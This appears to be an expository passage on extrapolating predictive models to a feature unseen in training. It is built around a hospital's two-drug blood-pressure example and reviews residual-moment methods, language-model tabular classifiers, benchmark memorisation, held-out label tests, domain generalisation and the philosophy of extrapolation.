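Before paying for new pressure readings, the hospital can look for evidence, already in hand or cheaply available, that limits what the second drug's effect could be. It may learn something from the scatter in its old readings, the drug's name, or records from another clinic that prescribes both drugs but never measured the fall in pressure. Each of these sources helps only under certain conditions, and the hospital often gets a plausible number even when those conditions fail.

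### Scatter from an unrecorded drug

In the earlier case where a fifth of the study patients took a full dose of the second drug without anyone recording it, the average fall is 10·x1 + 3 under relation B and 8·x1 under C. We can't determine what the second drug does from these averages alone, because the extra 3 mmHg could come from bed rest, and a slightly weaker first drug would produce 8·x1 on its own.

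Guo and colleagues study this problem in their two-laboratory example, where Lab B wants to predict diagnoses that only Lab A has. The two labs' models should agree about the blood test, which both labs record. For any given blood test result, averaging Lab A's predictions over its patients' lifestyles should give the same number as averaging Lab B's predictions over its patients' genomes. Guo and colleagues call this marginal consistency, and their Theorem 1 shows that it barely constrains Lab B's model. For any model that meets the condition, there are others arbitrarily far from it that also meet it.

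The hospital's numbers show why. If B is true, patients on a standard dose of the first drug have an average fall of 13 mmHg. A new model that uses x2 must reproduce this average:

0.8·(prediction without the second drug) + 0.2·(prediction with it) = 13

The true values, 10 and 25, satisfy this equation, but so do 13 and 13, and 0 and 65. Each 1 mmHg decrease in the first prediction requires a 4 mmHg increase in the second, and the equation sets no limit on the size of these changes.

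The way out is to look at the *residuals*, meaning each patient's reading minus the average for that dose. Leave out the measurement noise for a moment. Under B, the fifth who took the second drug have residuals of +12 and the rest have −3. Under C, at a standard dose, the fifth have −8 and the rest have +2. The residuals average zero in both cases, but they are lopsided in opposite directions. The *third moment*, which is the average of the cubed residuals, measures this. If the second drug changes the fall by b, patients who took it have residuals of 0.8·b and the others have −0.2·b, so

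third moment = 0.2·(0.8·b)³ + 0.8·(−0.2·b)³ = 0.096·b³

This is 324 for b = 15 and −96 for b = −10. Dividing by 0.096 and taking the cube root gives b, including its sign.

The variance would not show the sign of b, because the second drug adds 0.16·b² to it whether b is positive or negative. Measurement noise also adds an unknown amount to the variance, but it adds nothing to the third moment if it is symmetric around zero, because the positive and negative cubes cancel.

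Guo and colleagues prove a general version. In the hospital's notation, for patients at a given dose of the first drug,

third moment of residuals = (effect per dose of x2)³ · (third moment of x2) + (third moment of the noise)

where the third moment of x2 is the average cubed distance of x2 from its own mean. The formula is exact if the relation is a straight line in x2, whatever shape it has in the other features, and approximate otherwise. It can also detect interactions, because the hospital can apply it at each dose of the first drug separately. Under B, the third moment is 324 at every dose. Under C, it is 0 for patients who took none of the first drug, −96 at a standard dose and −768 at a double dose.

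The hospital cannot calculate 0.096 from its own table, which has no x2 column. It has to estimate the number from a second clinic that records the drug, just as Guo and colleagues estimate the corresponding figure from Lab B's data. This assumes that patients at both places use the drug equally often. If only 5% of the second clinic's patients took it, the hospital would divide by about 0.043 and estimate an effect of 19.6 mmHg instead of the true 15 mmHg.

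If a share p of patients take a full dose and the rest take none, the third central moment of x2 is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). This is zero when half the patients take the drug. The residuals are then b/2 and −b/2 in equal numbers, which is symmetric for every b, so the method cannot detect any effect. The hospital would notice the failure because the calculation would require dividing by zero.

The third moment of x2 is also zero when nobody in the study took the drug, which was the hospital's original problem. This failure is easier to miss because the result looks like a measurement. If a fifth of the second clinic's patients take the drug, the hospital divides a residual moment of 0 by 0.096 and concludes that the drug has no effect, which is relation A again.

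Lopsided noise can also make the estimate wrong. Suppose the second drug does nothing, but a few study patients had unusually small falls for some unrelated reason, giving the noise a third moment of −96. The hospital would conclude that b is −10. The method also assumes that the unrecorded feature is independent of the recorded ones, which fails if doctors give the second drug mainly to patients on high doses of the first.

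Cubing also magnifies random error. If each reading has noise of 10 mmHg, the hospital needs about 600 patients at one dose for the third moment to be two standard errors from zero when b is 15, and about 4,000 when b is −10.

Guo and colleagues built MomentLearn, a predictor based on this idea, and tested it on simulated data with skewed inputs and 10,000 labelled examples from the first environment. They compared it with a "marginal" predictor, which ignores the new feature, and an "oracle" trained on plentiful labelled data that included the feature. Each figure below is an average squared error over five random relations.

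| Correct relation | Oracle | MomentLearn | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| With interactions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| With interactions and squares | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.75 |
| With interactions, lopsided noise | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

With interactions, MomentLearn came close to the oracle, though its errors varied a lot between relations (standard deviation 0.48). It also did well with squared terms, where the method is only approximate in theory. Asymmetric noise eliminated its advantage, as expected from the formula.

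Guo and colleagues also ran a small test on data from real cars. The labelled data lacked the cars' weight, and the method had to predict fuel economy from weight and acceleration. Its error was 1.09, compared with 1.46 for the marginal predictor. This is encouraging because the method did better even though its theory assumes that the inputs are independent, and weight is surely related to the number of cylinders, which the labelled data did include. But the dataset was so small that they enlarged it to 232 rows by drawing the same cars repeatedly.

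Guo and colleagues compared MomentLearn with a model trained directly on a few examples that had both the new feature and the label. MomentLearn was more accurate until that model had about 100 such examples, in a simulation that favoured MomentLearn because the hidden feature's coefficient was more than twice the size of the other two combined. So if the hospital can measure the fall in 100 patients at the second clinic, it should probably do that rather than try to estimate the feature's effect from thousands of old residuals.

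### What the name of a column adds

The methods so far use only the numbers in the x2 column, not its heading. A doctor who sees the heading "amlodipine" knows that this is a blood-pressure drug and expects something like B. If the heading is "naproxen", the doctor expects something closer to C. Large language models can also use the heading, because they were trained on a lot of text about both drugs. The hospital needs no new labels for this, but the evidence still comes from labels that other people collected and wrote about.

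Noh, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *LBC*, built a classifier on this idea. The classifier turns each table row into a sentence that lists every column's name and value, followed by a question about the class. They fine-tuned two language models, GPT-J and Llama 3, on sentences with only the familiar columns. For a new case, the classifier puts the new columns at the front of the sentence and leaves the rest in their training order. It also replaces many numbers with categories, because words carry more meaning for a language model, and counts synonyms such as "yeah" towards the answer "yes".

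To test this, they took eleven public tables and deleted a random half of the columns from the training data, then put them back for testing. They compared LBC with five standard methods trained on the remaining columns. On the eight tables with two classes, LBC with GPT-J averaged 81.7% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the best standard method, a decision tree. On seven of the eleven tables, the better of the two language models beat the best standard method by a statistically significant margin. On a table of loan applications, LBC was right for 81.3% of cases and the best standard method for 70.3%, but on a table of salaries the two were practically equal.

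The standard methods never saw the restored columns, so LBC had more information as well as a different kind of model, and this comparison can't show how much the names contributed. In an experiment that comes closer, Noh and colleagues trained a model on the sentence format without any real columns, then inserted single names and values to see which answer it rated more likely. With an income of 0, it predicted a high risk in issuing a credit card, which matched the data. With a column called "Direct.B", it rated "yes" and "no" about equally likely.

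Noh and colleagues therefore list unintelligible names and very recent topics among LBC's limitations. A drug approved after pretraining would be a very recent topic, but its name might still contain a clue, since drugs whose names end in "-olol" are usually beta blockers, which lower blood pressure. A heading such as "drug 2" would leave the model with no more information about the drug than the hospital's original software had.

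Researchers often test the value of column names by shuffling them. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Correctness* that this can be misleading, because a wrong name may do harm even if the right one does no good. They instead replaced the names with neutral ones and tested TabLLM, a language-model classifier, on nine tables. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing scores 0.5. The real names raised the average AUROC by 0.088 over neutral names when the model had no labelled examples, but by only 0.007 when it had 512.

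On a table of German credit applicants, which is also one of LBC's eleven, shuffling the names lowered the score by 0.066. Neutral labels did about as well as the real names, so the drop came from the harm done by wrong names, and the shuffling test alone would have made the real names look useful. On a table of bank customers, the real names beat neutral labels by 0.089, but shuffled names did slightly better still. Sheem and colleagues also checked 18 published claims that this kind of knowledge improves predictions, and found a suitable comparison behind only one.

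The gain shrinks with more labels because the model can learn from them what it would otherwise have to get from the names. It cannot learn about an unseen feature this way, so the figure for zero labelled examples is more relevant. That figure is only a rough guide, since it measures the combined value of all the names in a table.

Few benchmarks test new columns. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 tables and four kinds of model, but only tests columns that disappear after training. They explain that models typically discard added columns and generally perform no worse when columns are added. But if a model discards the new column, its prediction stays the same, and that prediction may be badly wrong for the patient on both drugs.

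### Whether the answer was already in the training text

Deleting a column hides it from fine-tuning but not from pretraining. LBC's tables are popular public datasets, so the language models' pretraining data may have included them with every column and label. If it did, the restored columns were not unseen features.

There is good evidence that this happens. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tables. Both models had memorised the opening rows of every table that was online before 2021, and there was evidence that they had memorised more of some, such as Titanic and Iris. The tests found no memorisation of newer tables. A companion *Elephants Never Forget* paper (2024) reports that models had learned how a table's columns depend on one another even when they had memorised only part of the table. A model may therefore have learned how a column relates to the label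 even if it cannot reproduce any row.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, used a more sensitive test. They hid a fifth of the values in a row and asked a model to pick the right ones from five options. If it did significantly better than chance, they concluded that it already had some knowledge of the table. Of two tables that are also in LBC, every model in their final list met this criterion on a census table of incomes (included in LBC as "Salary"), and none met it on a table of blood donors.

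LBC had no significant advantage on either of these tables, so there is no gain there for prior knowledge to explain. Its largest gains were on the tables of loans and credit-card applications, which Silvestri and colleagues did not test (their "credit" table is a different one). They stress that their test can detect a model's prior knowledge of a table but can never rule it out. It is unclear how much of LBC's advantage would remain on a table that no model had encountered.

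Hiding the column names also can't settle whether a language model has memorised a table. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) used 18 standard tables that "almost certainly appear in pretraining". Replacing their column names with anonymous ones had only weak and inconsistent effects on a language model's accuracy, and the model's advantage depended more on the exact values in each row. The model could have recognised the tables from their numbers, but the experiment didn't rule out other explanations. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) adds newer tables to the same kind of comparison, including two synthetic ones from 2025 whose rows cannot have been in the pretraining text. But it warns that hiding names cannot rule out memorisation, because doing so also removes meaning that a model could legitimately use.

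New rows solve only part of the problem, because the relation between the columns may already have been described. Many texts, for example, explain that people with higher incomes are more likely to get a loan. This is good for the hospital, which wants a model that has learned what naproxen does. But these benchmarks therefore mostly measure performance on features whose effects are already described, and give little idea of how a language model would do with a drug that nobody has written about.

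If the answer is in the text, the hospital can also look for it directly. A language model that predicts a small fall because of the word "naproxen" is relying on studies that a pharmacologist could read. The pharmacologist could check who took part, what dose they took and whether they were on the same first drug, which the model's prediction doesn't show.

### Records of both drugs without the outcome

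Suppose the second clinic can share 50,000 records that list every patient's drugs, age and diagnoses, but no pressure readings. Many of these patients take both drugs, so the records are probably of some use.

Companies that predict clicks on advertisements face a similar problem every day, because new adverts and websites keep appearing. Wu, Yang and Yan (2021), in *Towards Open-World Feature Extrapolation*, treat each such item as a feature. A neural network normally learns an *embedding* for each feature, which is a list of numbers that represents it in later calculations. A feature that never occurred in training has no learned embedding. Their method, FATE, constructs one from the features that occur alongside it:

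1. Link every record to each feature that it contains.
2. Give each record a combination of its features' embeddings.
3. Give each feature, including the new ones, a combination of its records' embeddings.
4. Repeat the last two steps a few times, so that information travels further along the links.

FATE learns how to combine the embeddings by training on known features. In one version, the program hides some of these features, constructs their embeddings as if they were new, and adjusts the method so that the resulting predictions match the labels. FATE needs no labels for the new features, but it relies heavily on labels for the old ones.

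Wu and colleagues tested FATE on six datasets with between 219 and 4,006 features, and the training data included 30% to 80% of them. Its accuracy was on average 7.3% higher than that of a network that ignored the new features. Cruder ways of borrowing from familiar features, such as averaging their embeddings, often did worse than ignoring the new ones. On two sets of advertising records, FATE raised the AUROC of an ordinary neural network from 0.693 to 0.710 (Avazu) and from 0.764 to 0.772 (Criteo). Wu and colleagues note that researchers in this field consider even a gain of 0.004 significant.

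FATE would not solve the hospital's problem, however. The clinic's records show which patients take which drugs. Relations A, B and C describe how far the pressure falls at given doses, and they make no claim about who takes what. The records are therefore equally probable under all three, and by Bayes' rule they don't change the odds between them. In symbols, the probability of a complete record is

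p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where x stands for the features and y for the label. Unlabelled records provide evidence about p(x), but A, B and C differ only in p(y | x). Fifty million records would leave the hospital in the same position as fifty thousand, unless it adds an assumption that connects the two factors.

In their theoretical analysis, Wu and colleagues assume that old and new features come from the same distribution. If so, a rule that turns co-occurrence into a good embedding for old features should also work for new ones. The assumption is plausible for adverts, where a company has labels for hundreds of thousands of similar features, but the hospital can't learn such a rule from labels for one drug.

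Co-occurrence could also mislead. Many older people have both high blood pressure and arthritis, so records will often list naproxen next to a blood-pressure drug, although naproxen tends to raise blood pressure and the other drug lowers it. Two brands of the same pill have identical effects but will almost never appear together, because nobody needs both. Repeating the steps can help link the brands, since both occur in patients with the same diagnosis, but it can also link naproxen to blood-pressure drugs, because patients on naproxen share many of those diagnoses.

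Unlabelled records can settle the question if the new feature is another way of measuring something the old model already uses. Suppose the second clinic records the concentration of the first drug in each patient's blood instead of the dose. The hospital could use patients with both measurements to learn how to convert concentration to dose, then apply its old model to the converted dose. Guo and colleagues prove that predictions of this kind approach the correct ones as the noise in the conversion shrinks. Their theorem assumes that the concentration determines the fall, apart from noise, and that the conversion works in both directions. It doesn't help with a second drug whose effect is unrelated to the first drug's concentration.

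An even stronger assumption allows a method to work with a single unlabelled case. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, suppose that two sets of hidden factors produce each image. One set determines the label and stays within the range seen in training, while the other may take new values outside that range. In a picture of a cow on the moon, the cow belongs to the first set and the background to the second. They prove that if the new factors affect few enough pixels, a method can identify the cow however strange the background is. If the new factors can affect every pixel, as a change of camera angle does, the change must be moderate and the classes must look different enough.

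Both results require that the factors with new values do not affect the label, and Kong and colleagues state that extrapolation is impossible if they do. Assuming no effect is safe for the moon behind a cow, but for the patient on both drugs it means assuming that the second drug does nothing, which is relation A.

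## Testing an extrapolation on held-out labelled data

Assumptions and indirect evidence can narrow the prediction for the patient on both drugs, but checking it requires new labels. The hospital could give both drugs to a few volunteers and measure the fall in pressure. The 20% of study patients it set aside earlier couldn't test the prediction, because relations A, B and C all give the same predictions for them. Those relations give different predictions for the volunteers, so a handful of volunteers can be enough to tell them apart.

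### How many patients it takes

Suppose the choice is between A, which predicts a fall of 10 mmHg for a standard dose of both drugs, and C, which predicts 0. Single readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation σ of 10 mmHg, so a reading of 7 could easily occur under either relation. The average of n readings scatters less, with a standard deviation of σ/√n. The best rule is to choose A if the average is above 5, the midpoint, and C if it is below. The rule goes wrong only when the average strays past the midpoint, so

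probability of naming the right relation = Φ(√n·gap / 2σ)

where the gap is the difference between the two predictions. The same expression appeared in the theorem about cross-validation, as a ceiling on what any test of the old labels could achieve. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for new labels it is exactly what the best test achieves. (If the volunteers take different doses, the gap is the square root of the average squared difference.)

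With one volunteer the probability is Φ(0.5), or 69%, and with 11 it is 95%. The gap is zero for patients on the first drug alone, so the probability stays at 50% however many of them the hospital measures. The number of patients needed for 95% reliability is n = (3.29·σ/gap)², rounded up.

| Patients sampled | To tell A from B | To tell A from C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose of the first drug only | no number is enough | no number is enough |
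| Standard dose of the second drug only | 5 | no number is enough |
| Standard dose of the first, a tenth of a dose of the second | 481 | 1,083 |
| Standard dose of both | 5 | 11 |
| Double dose of the first, standard dose of the second | 5 | 3 |

Testing the second drug alone, as in the second row, cannot distinguish A from C because they make the same predictions for those patients. This is true even though the test varies the unseen feature and seems the obvious first experiment. Doubling the dose of the first drug, as in the last row, doubles the gap between A and C, which cuts the number of patients needed by about a factor of four. But the hospital then learns about patients on a double dose, and has to rely on A or C being correct to draw conclusions about a standard dose.

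When the rule must choose among all three relations, 12 patients on a standard dose of both drugs are enough for it to choose the true one at least 95% of the time, whichever that is. Choosing from a list is easier than confirming a prediction, though. If the true fall were 6 mmHg, the rule would usually choose A, even though none of the three relations is right. The hospital should therefore also report the average fall, which with 11 patients has a 95% interval of about 6 mmHg either way. To show that A's prediction is correct to within 5 mmHg, the hospital could require a 90% interval around the average to lie entirely between 5 and 15 mmHg. It would then need about 44 patients to have a 90% chance of passing when A is exactly right.

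### Labels from just past the edge

A full dose of an untried combination may be too dangerous to give anyone. One compromise is to collect labels only slightly outside the training data, and Aguilar and colleagues work out when this is enough for a value beyond the observed range. They assume that two relations start to diverge right at the edge, and that the difference between them grows by at least r for every unit past it. If the analyst spreads n labels evenly over a strip of width δ beyond the edge, the typical gap is at least r·δ/√3, so the best test is right with probability of at least

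Φ(√n·r·δ / (2√3·σ))

In the hospital's study, the highest dose of the first drug was a double dose. Beyond it, one relation might continue in a straight line while another stays flat at 20 mmHg, so the difference between them grows at a rate r of 10 mmHg per dose. To tell them apart with 95% reliability, the hospital needs about 33 patients on between 2 and 3 doses. It needs 130 if the doses are between 2 and 2.5, and about 3,250 if they are between 2 and 2.1. Halving the strip quadruples the number of labels needed. If the difference instead grows with the square of the distance from the double dose, halving the strip multiplies the number by 16.

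Aguilar and colleagues tried this on the sine curve, in the same 300 trials where cross-validation picked the right set of input features 244 times. Choosing by the error on points just past the training range picked the right set in all 300. It also stayed right when they varied the standard deviation of the noise from 0.001 to 1. This was a favourable case, because the polynomials that closely match the sine curve inside the training range begin to diverge from it almost immediately outside.

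A small step along a new feature may be much less informative. In the table above, A and C differ by only 1 mmHg at a tenth of a dose of the second drug, and telling them apart takes over a thousand patients. Worse, the relations may not diverge at all at low doses. Suppose the second drug does nothing up to half a dose, then blocks the first drug increasingly until the block is complete at a full dose. This relation agrees with A for every patient on up to half a dose, so labels from those patients again leave the hospital at 50%. And if the feature is yes-or-no, such as whether a patient has a pacemaker, no small step is possible. Doctors may have good reasons to begin with low doses, but a result at low doses supports a prediction for a full dose only if someone can rule out a threshold in between.

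### Running the test

The calculations above suggest a procedure:

1. Write down the rival relations, including unwelcome ones that a pharmacologist considers possible.
2. Work out what each predicts for the inputs that the model will meet, and find where the predictions differ most.
3. Collect labels there. If the inputs that matter most in practice lie elsewhere, collect some from those too.
4. Before looking at any of the new labels, fix their number and the result that will count as a pass.
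5. Keep these labels out of all fitting and tuning until the test is over.

The last two steps are easy to break without noticing. If bad models each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, an analyst who tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. Using the labels for fitting is even worse. If the hospital adds a free coefficient for x2 and fits it to the 11 volunteers, the model will match their average perfectly whichever relation is true, so a good score on those volunteers is no evidence for the model. Once the test is over, the hospital can add the labels to its training data and will probably get a better model, but it will need new volunteers to test that model.

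### What to hold out

A random split is designed to produce held-out examples that resemble the training examples. To test how well a method performs on something new, the analyst has to hold out every example with that new feature, such as all the readings from one patient, all the patients in one ward, or all the cases above a certain value.

A model can score much lower on data from a new source than on held-out data from the sources it was trained on. Aguilar and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes from three hospitals. Its AUROC was about 0.998 on images from the same hospitals and 0.754 on images from a new hospital. A random split of the original images would have shown almost no room for improvement. Much of the drop came from differences in colour, because laboratories stain their samples differently. When the researchers converted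 every image to one standard stain, the AUROC for the new hospital rose to 0.984.

Holding out a group can also reveal a large difference between models that perform almost equally well on familiar cases. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues predicted how long planets take to orbit their stars, training on 1,881 planets close to their star and testing on 481 further out. A straight-line fit and a neural network received the same inputs, the logarithms of the planet's distance and the star's mass. Close to the star, the straight-line fit had an error of 4.2% and the neural network 4.4%. Further out, the errors were 3.8% and 60.9%. The straight-line fit did well because Kepler's third law is linear in these logarithms.

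These experiments were possible because the data included several hospitals and a wide range of distances. The hospital's table contains no patients on the second drug, so no split of it can test that drug's effect. If the hospital has records for eight other drugs that patients combined with the first, it can hold out each drug in turn and check how well its method predicts that drug's effect, for instance from the drug's name. This treats the second drug as another draw from the same pool as the other eight. The sample size is eight, however many patients took those drugs. Eight successes out of eight are compatible, at the 95% level, with a method that fails for 31% of drugs.

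The same reasoning applies to the volunteers. Suppose the average fall varies between clinics with a standard deviation of about 5 mmHg, because their cuffs or patients differ. Then even with unlimited volunteers at a single clinic, the hospital would distinguish A from C with a probability of only Φ(1), or 84%. The hospital can spread the volunteers over many clinics. Alternatively, it can also measure patients on the first drug alone at the same clinic and compare the two groups, which removes any effect the clinic has on both. This comparison needs 22 patients in each group for 95% reliability. The hospital should assign the second drug at random, because doctors might otherwise give it to sicker patients, and the difference between the groups would partly reflect that.

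### Why a random sample of new cases is not enough

A hospital that has started using its model could label a random sample of new patients and check the model's overall accuracy. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of those patients takes both drugs. Then

overall accuracy = 0.999·(accuracy without the second drug) + 0.001·(accuracy with it)

If the model goes from always right to always wrong for patients on both drugs, overall accuracy drops by 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for a sample of ordinary size to detect. A random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including no patients on both drugs. To be 95% sure of getting at least 11 such patients, the hospital would have to label about 17,000 patients.

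The hospital needs far fewer measurements if it looks for these patients first. The prescription shows who takes the second drug, so the hospital can search 17,000 prescriptions and measure the pressure of only 11 patients. It should then report the accuracy for this group separately. If it also needs an overall figure, it can combine the two accuracies with the weights in the formula.

For a prediction that is either right or wrong, two standard formulas give the number of labels. Neither depends on how the model works. The first comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent results can stray from the true rate p:

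probability that the measured accuracy is off by ε or more ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 and ε to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/0.005, so 738 labels are enough to estimate accuracy to within 5 points at 95% confidence. Halving the margin to 2.5 points requires 2,952 labels. The inequality allows for the worst case, and the usual normal approximation gives only 385 labels for the 5-point margin. Under the inequality, making the 5-point margin hold for 20 models at once requires only 1,337 labels, because the number grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

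The other formula is for failures that should be rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of n successes in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So about 300 successes without a failure support a failure rate under 1% at 95% confidence. With no failures in n cases, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so the analyst needs about 3,000 cases to support a rate under 0.1%. If one case fails, the analyst needs 473 cases instead of 299 to support the 1% limit. The same calculation gives the sildenafil figure, where 16 men without a reported problem could not rule out a risk as high as 17%.

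All of these labels have to come from patients taking both drugs. If the hospital labelled 738 randomly chosen patients, fewer than one on average would be taking both.

### Training rivals on purpose

The procedure starts with a list of rivals, but a list is hard to write when the inputs are photographs. A program can produce one. Lee and colleagues train a neural network with several outputs, or "heads", each of which makes its own prediction. The method, DivDis, works as follows:

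1. Train every head to fit the labelled examples.
2. At the same time, give the network unlabelled inputs from the new setting and penalise it when knowing one head's prediction helps to guess another's.
3. Find the new inputs on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The penalty in the second step pushes the heads towards different features by making their predictions statistically independent. Rewarding disagreement would not ensure this, because a head that always gave the opposite of another's answer would disagree with it everywhere while using exactly the same feature.

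Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, after removing every training image in which a waterbird was on land or a landbird on water. A bird classifier and a background classifier then fit the labels equally well. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two other methods that used 128, one that added them to the training data and one that retrained the network's last layer on them. With two heads and the default of 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and choosing between them in the same way raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned the background and neither was a good choice. Similarly, McCormick's 60 networks for the pea crosses shared most of their error.

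A few labels can be enough to choose between two yes-or-no classifiers, because each label on an input where they disagree shows that one is right and the other is wrong. If the better classifier is right in 80% of the disagreements, five such labels identify it 94% of the time. If the two disagree on only 5% of new inputs, a random sample would need about 100 labels to include five useful ones. The five labels are a biased sample because the program picked the hardest cases, so the analyst needs a separate labelled set to estimate the chosen classifier's accuracy.

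DivDis did poorly on a dataset of celebrity faces. Its accuracy for the worst group was 55.0%, while another method reached 81.1% when its users tuned it with extra group labels. DivDis also needs unlabelled inputs in which the unseen feature varies. The hospital could use the second clinic's records for this, although they were of little use on their own. Even then, the selected head is only the best of those the program trained, and all of them could be wrong.

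Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, generate rivals by training several networks so that a small change to the input that affects one network's output has little effect on the others'. To avoid rivals that differ only on meaningless images, they also penalise sensitivity to changes that do not occur in a collection of unlabelled data. The choice of that collection is crucial for an unseen feature. If the hospital used its own table, in which x2 never changes, the penalty would make every network insensitive to the second drug, and all of them would give the same predictions as relation A about its effect. Teney and colleagues recommend a collection that includes the kind of inputs expected later. They also stress that their method only supplies candidates, and that choosing one requires labels from outside the training distribution, expertise or other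 added information.

### When the choice of model decides the result

Many researchers have to choose a model for a new domain without any labels from it. In *domain generalisation*, they train on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and test on another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) showed how much the results depend on how researchers choose the final model. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets, with 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain. They then chose among the settings in three ways: by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, by accuracy on each training domain when it was left out of training, and by accuracy on labelled data from the test domain.

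The effect was largest on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label differs in strength or direction between domains. The table gives the average accuracy in the new domain, where guessing would score 50%. Plain training minimises the average error over all the training data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

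| Labels used to choose the settings | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One hidden training domain at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

In the first row, IRM is no better than plain training, which is itself little better than guessing. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that IRM is a big improvement. Averaged over all seven datasets, none of the other eight methods beat plain training by more than about one point under any of the three ways of choosing.

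The group hold-out in the middle row, which hides a whole domain, gave the worst results here, even though it seems like a suitable way to imitate meeting a new domain. This is probably because Colored MNIST has only three domains, so hiding one for testing and another for choosing the model leaves only one for training. The method also assumes that the new domain is typical of the same family as the others, which is hard to justify with only three domains.

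Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless its developers say how to choose its settings, and that this choice requires assumptions about the new domain. They do not accept scores from the last row as a fair benchmark. They ask researchers who use such scores anyway to say so and to limit how often they consult the test labels. They limited themselves to 20 times per method.

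Later work has tried to improve how a model is chosen. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) sets aside a separate environment for choosing the model. In some of its experiments, the strength of a misleading association in that environment is between its strengths in the training and test environments. This resembles collecting labels just past the edge, with a whole environment in place of a strip of doses. Ye and colleagues look for models that are accurate on held-out data and whose internal features vary little between the training domains. In their experiments, the models selected this way were more accurate in new domains than those selected by the usual criteria. Their method would not help with the second drug, because if no training hospital used it, x2 has the same value in all of them, and comparing them cannot show how a model responds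 to a change in x2.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question the exercise itself. They point out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect a small labelled set of them.

### If there are labels, why extrapolate?

Their remark about cartoons relates to an old problem in the philosophy of science. Researchers test chemicals on rats because they cannot test them on people. To trust the result, they need to know that rats and people respond alike, but if they knew how people respond, they would not need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott notes in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that researchers usually turn to rats because they cannot test the prediction in people, so proposing that test does not solve the problem.

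The hospital faces a mild form of this circularity. If it can measure 11 patients on both drugs, it could average their readings without using the old study.

Steel replies that a good extrapolation needs some information about the target, but less than it would take to learn the answer from the target alone. He calls his method *comparative process tracing*, and *Models and mechanisms* also sets it out. Researchers first work out the chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect in the animal. They then compare the animal and the human only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. The best place to look is a late step through which the whole effect must pass, because any important difference earlier in the chain should show up there.

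His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People who had eaten it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers could not ethically give people aflatoxin, but they found that mice are extremely good at detoxifying it in the second phase of metabolism, while rats and humans are not. Human cells in a dish also developed the same kind of mutation as the livers of living rats. On this evidence, the rat is a better guide than the mouse to aflatoxin's effect on humans.

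The label counts support Steel's reply when there are few candidates. Eleven patients are enough to choose between A and C. Without the old study, the hospital would need about 385 patients to measure the average fall to within 1 mmHg at 95% confidence, and as many again for every other combination of doses. If the 11 patients' results favour A, the thousands of old readings give the precise figure, 10 mmHg per dose, so the new labels are needed only to choose the relation. DivDis also needs labels only to choose among candidates, which is why four labels could do more than 128.

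Extrapolation reduces the number of labels needed only if the candidates include the right relation, and this advantage disappears once labels are plentiful. In simulations by Guo and colleagues, a model trained directly on about 100 complete examples caught up with one that inferred the new feature's effect from old residuals. At that point the circularity objection is strong, and it makes sense to stop extrapolating and train on the new data.

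Steel's method is harder to use when the cause has never been present in the target. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that people had already been eating aflatoxin, so researchers were explaining cancers that had already occurred. A government that plans to hand out mosquito nets has to predict an effect that has not happened yet. Nets may reduce malaria in one region, but people in another might use them for fishing. Before anyone in the second region has a net, every household has zero nets and zero hung correctly, so these columns are constant, as in the hospital example. Researchers cannot learn how nets would work there from a survey of malaria cases. They could find out by handing out some nets, but then the answer would come from the target itself and they would no longer need to extrapolate.

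Some philosophers reject the demand to escape the circle. *External Validity* (2022) argues that the demand is misplaced for predictions, because we already know under what conditions such an inference is good. Even if that is right, someone still has to find out whether the conditions hold, and this is the difficult part for the nets. Julian Reiss holds that the framing encourages poor reasoning, and that researchers should ask what evidence they need about the target itself. His approach fits the hospital's position well, since old readings and new volunteers are both evidence about the same patient, and the formulas above show how much each contributes.

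Khosrowi suggests testing the parts of the chain that researchers can check without carrying out the full intervention. They could expose mosquitoes from the second region to the insecticide, and ask local people what they would do with a free net. The answers may be unreliable and are unlikely to show how large the effect will be, but they can reveal a difference that would invalidate the prediction. The hospital could similarly test in a dish whether the second drug changes how fast liver cells break down the first. If it does, A becomes doubtful before any volunteer has taken both drugs. Even if it doesn't, the second drug could still block the first in the blood vessels, a later step that the liver-cell test does not cover.

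## What a passed test does not show

Suppose the hospital runs its test, and the volunteers who take a standard dose of both drugs have an average fall of 0. Relation A predicted 10 and B predicted 25, so C is the only relation left on the list. The hospital concludes that the second drug blocks the first. But a relation that nobody put on the list passes the same test:

- D: fall = 10·x1 − 10·x2

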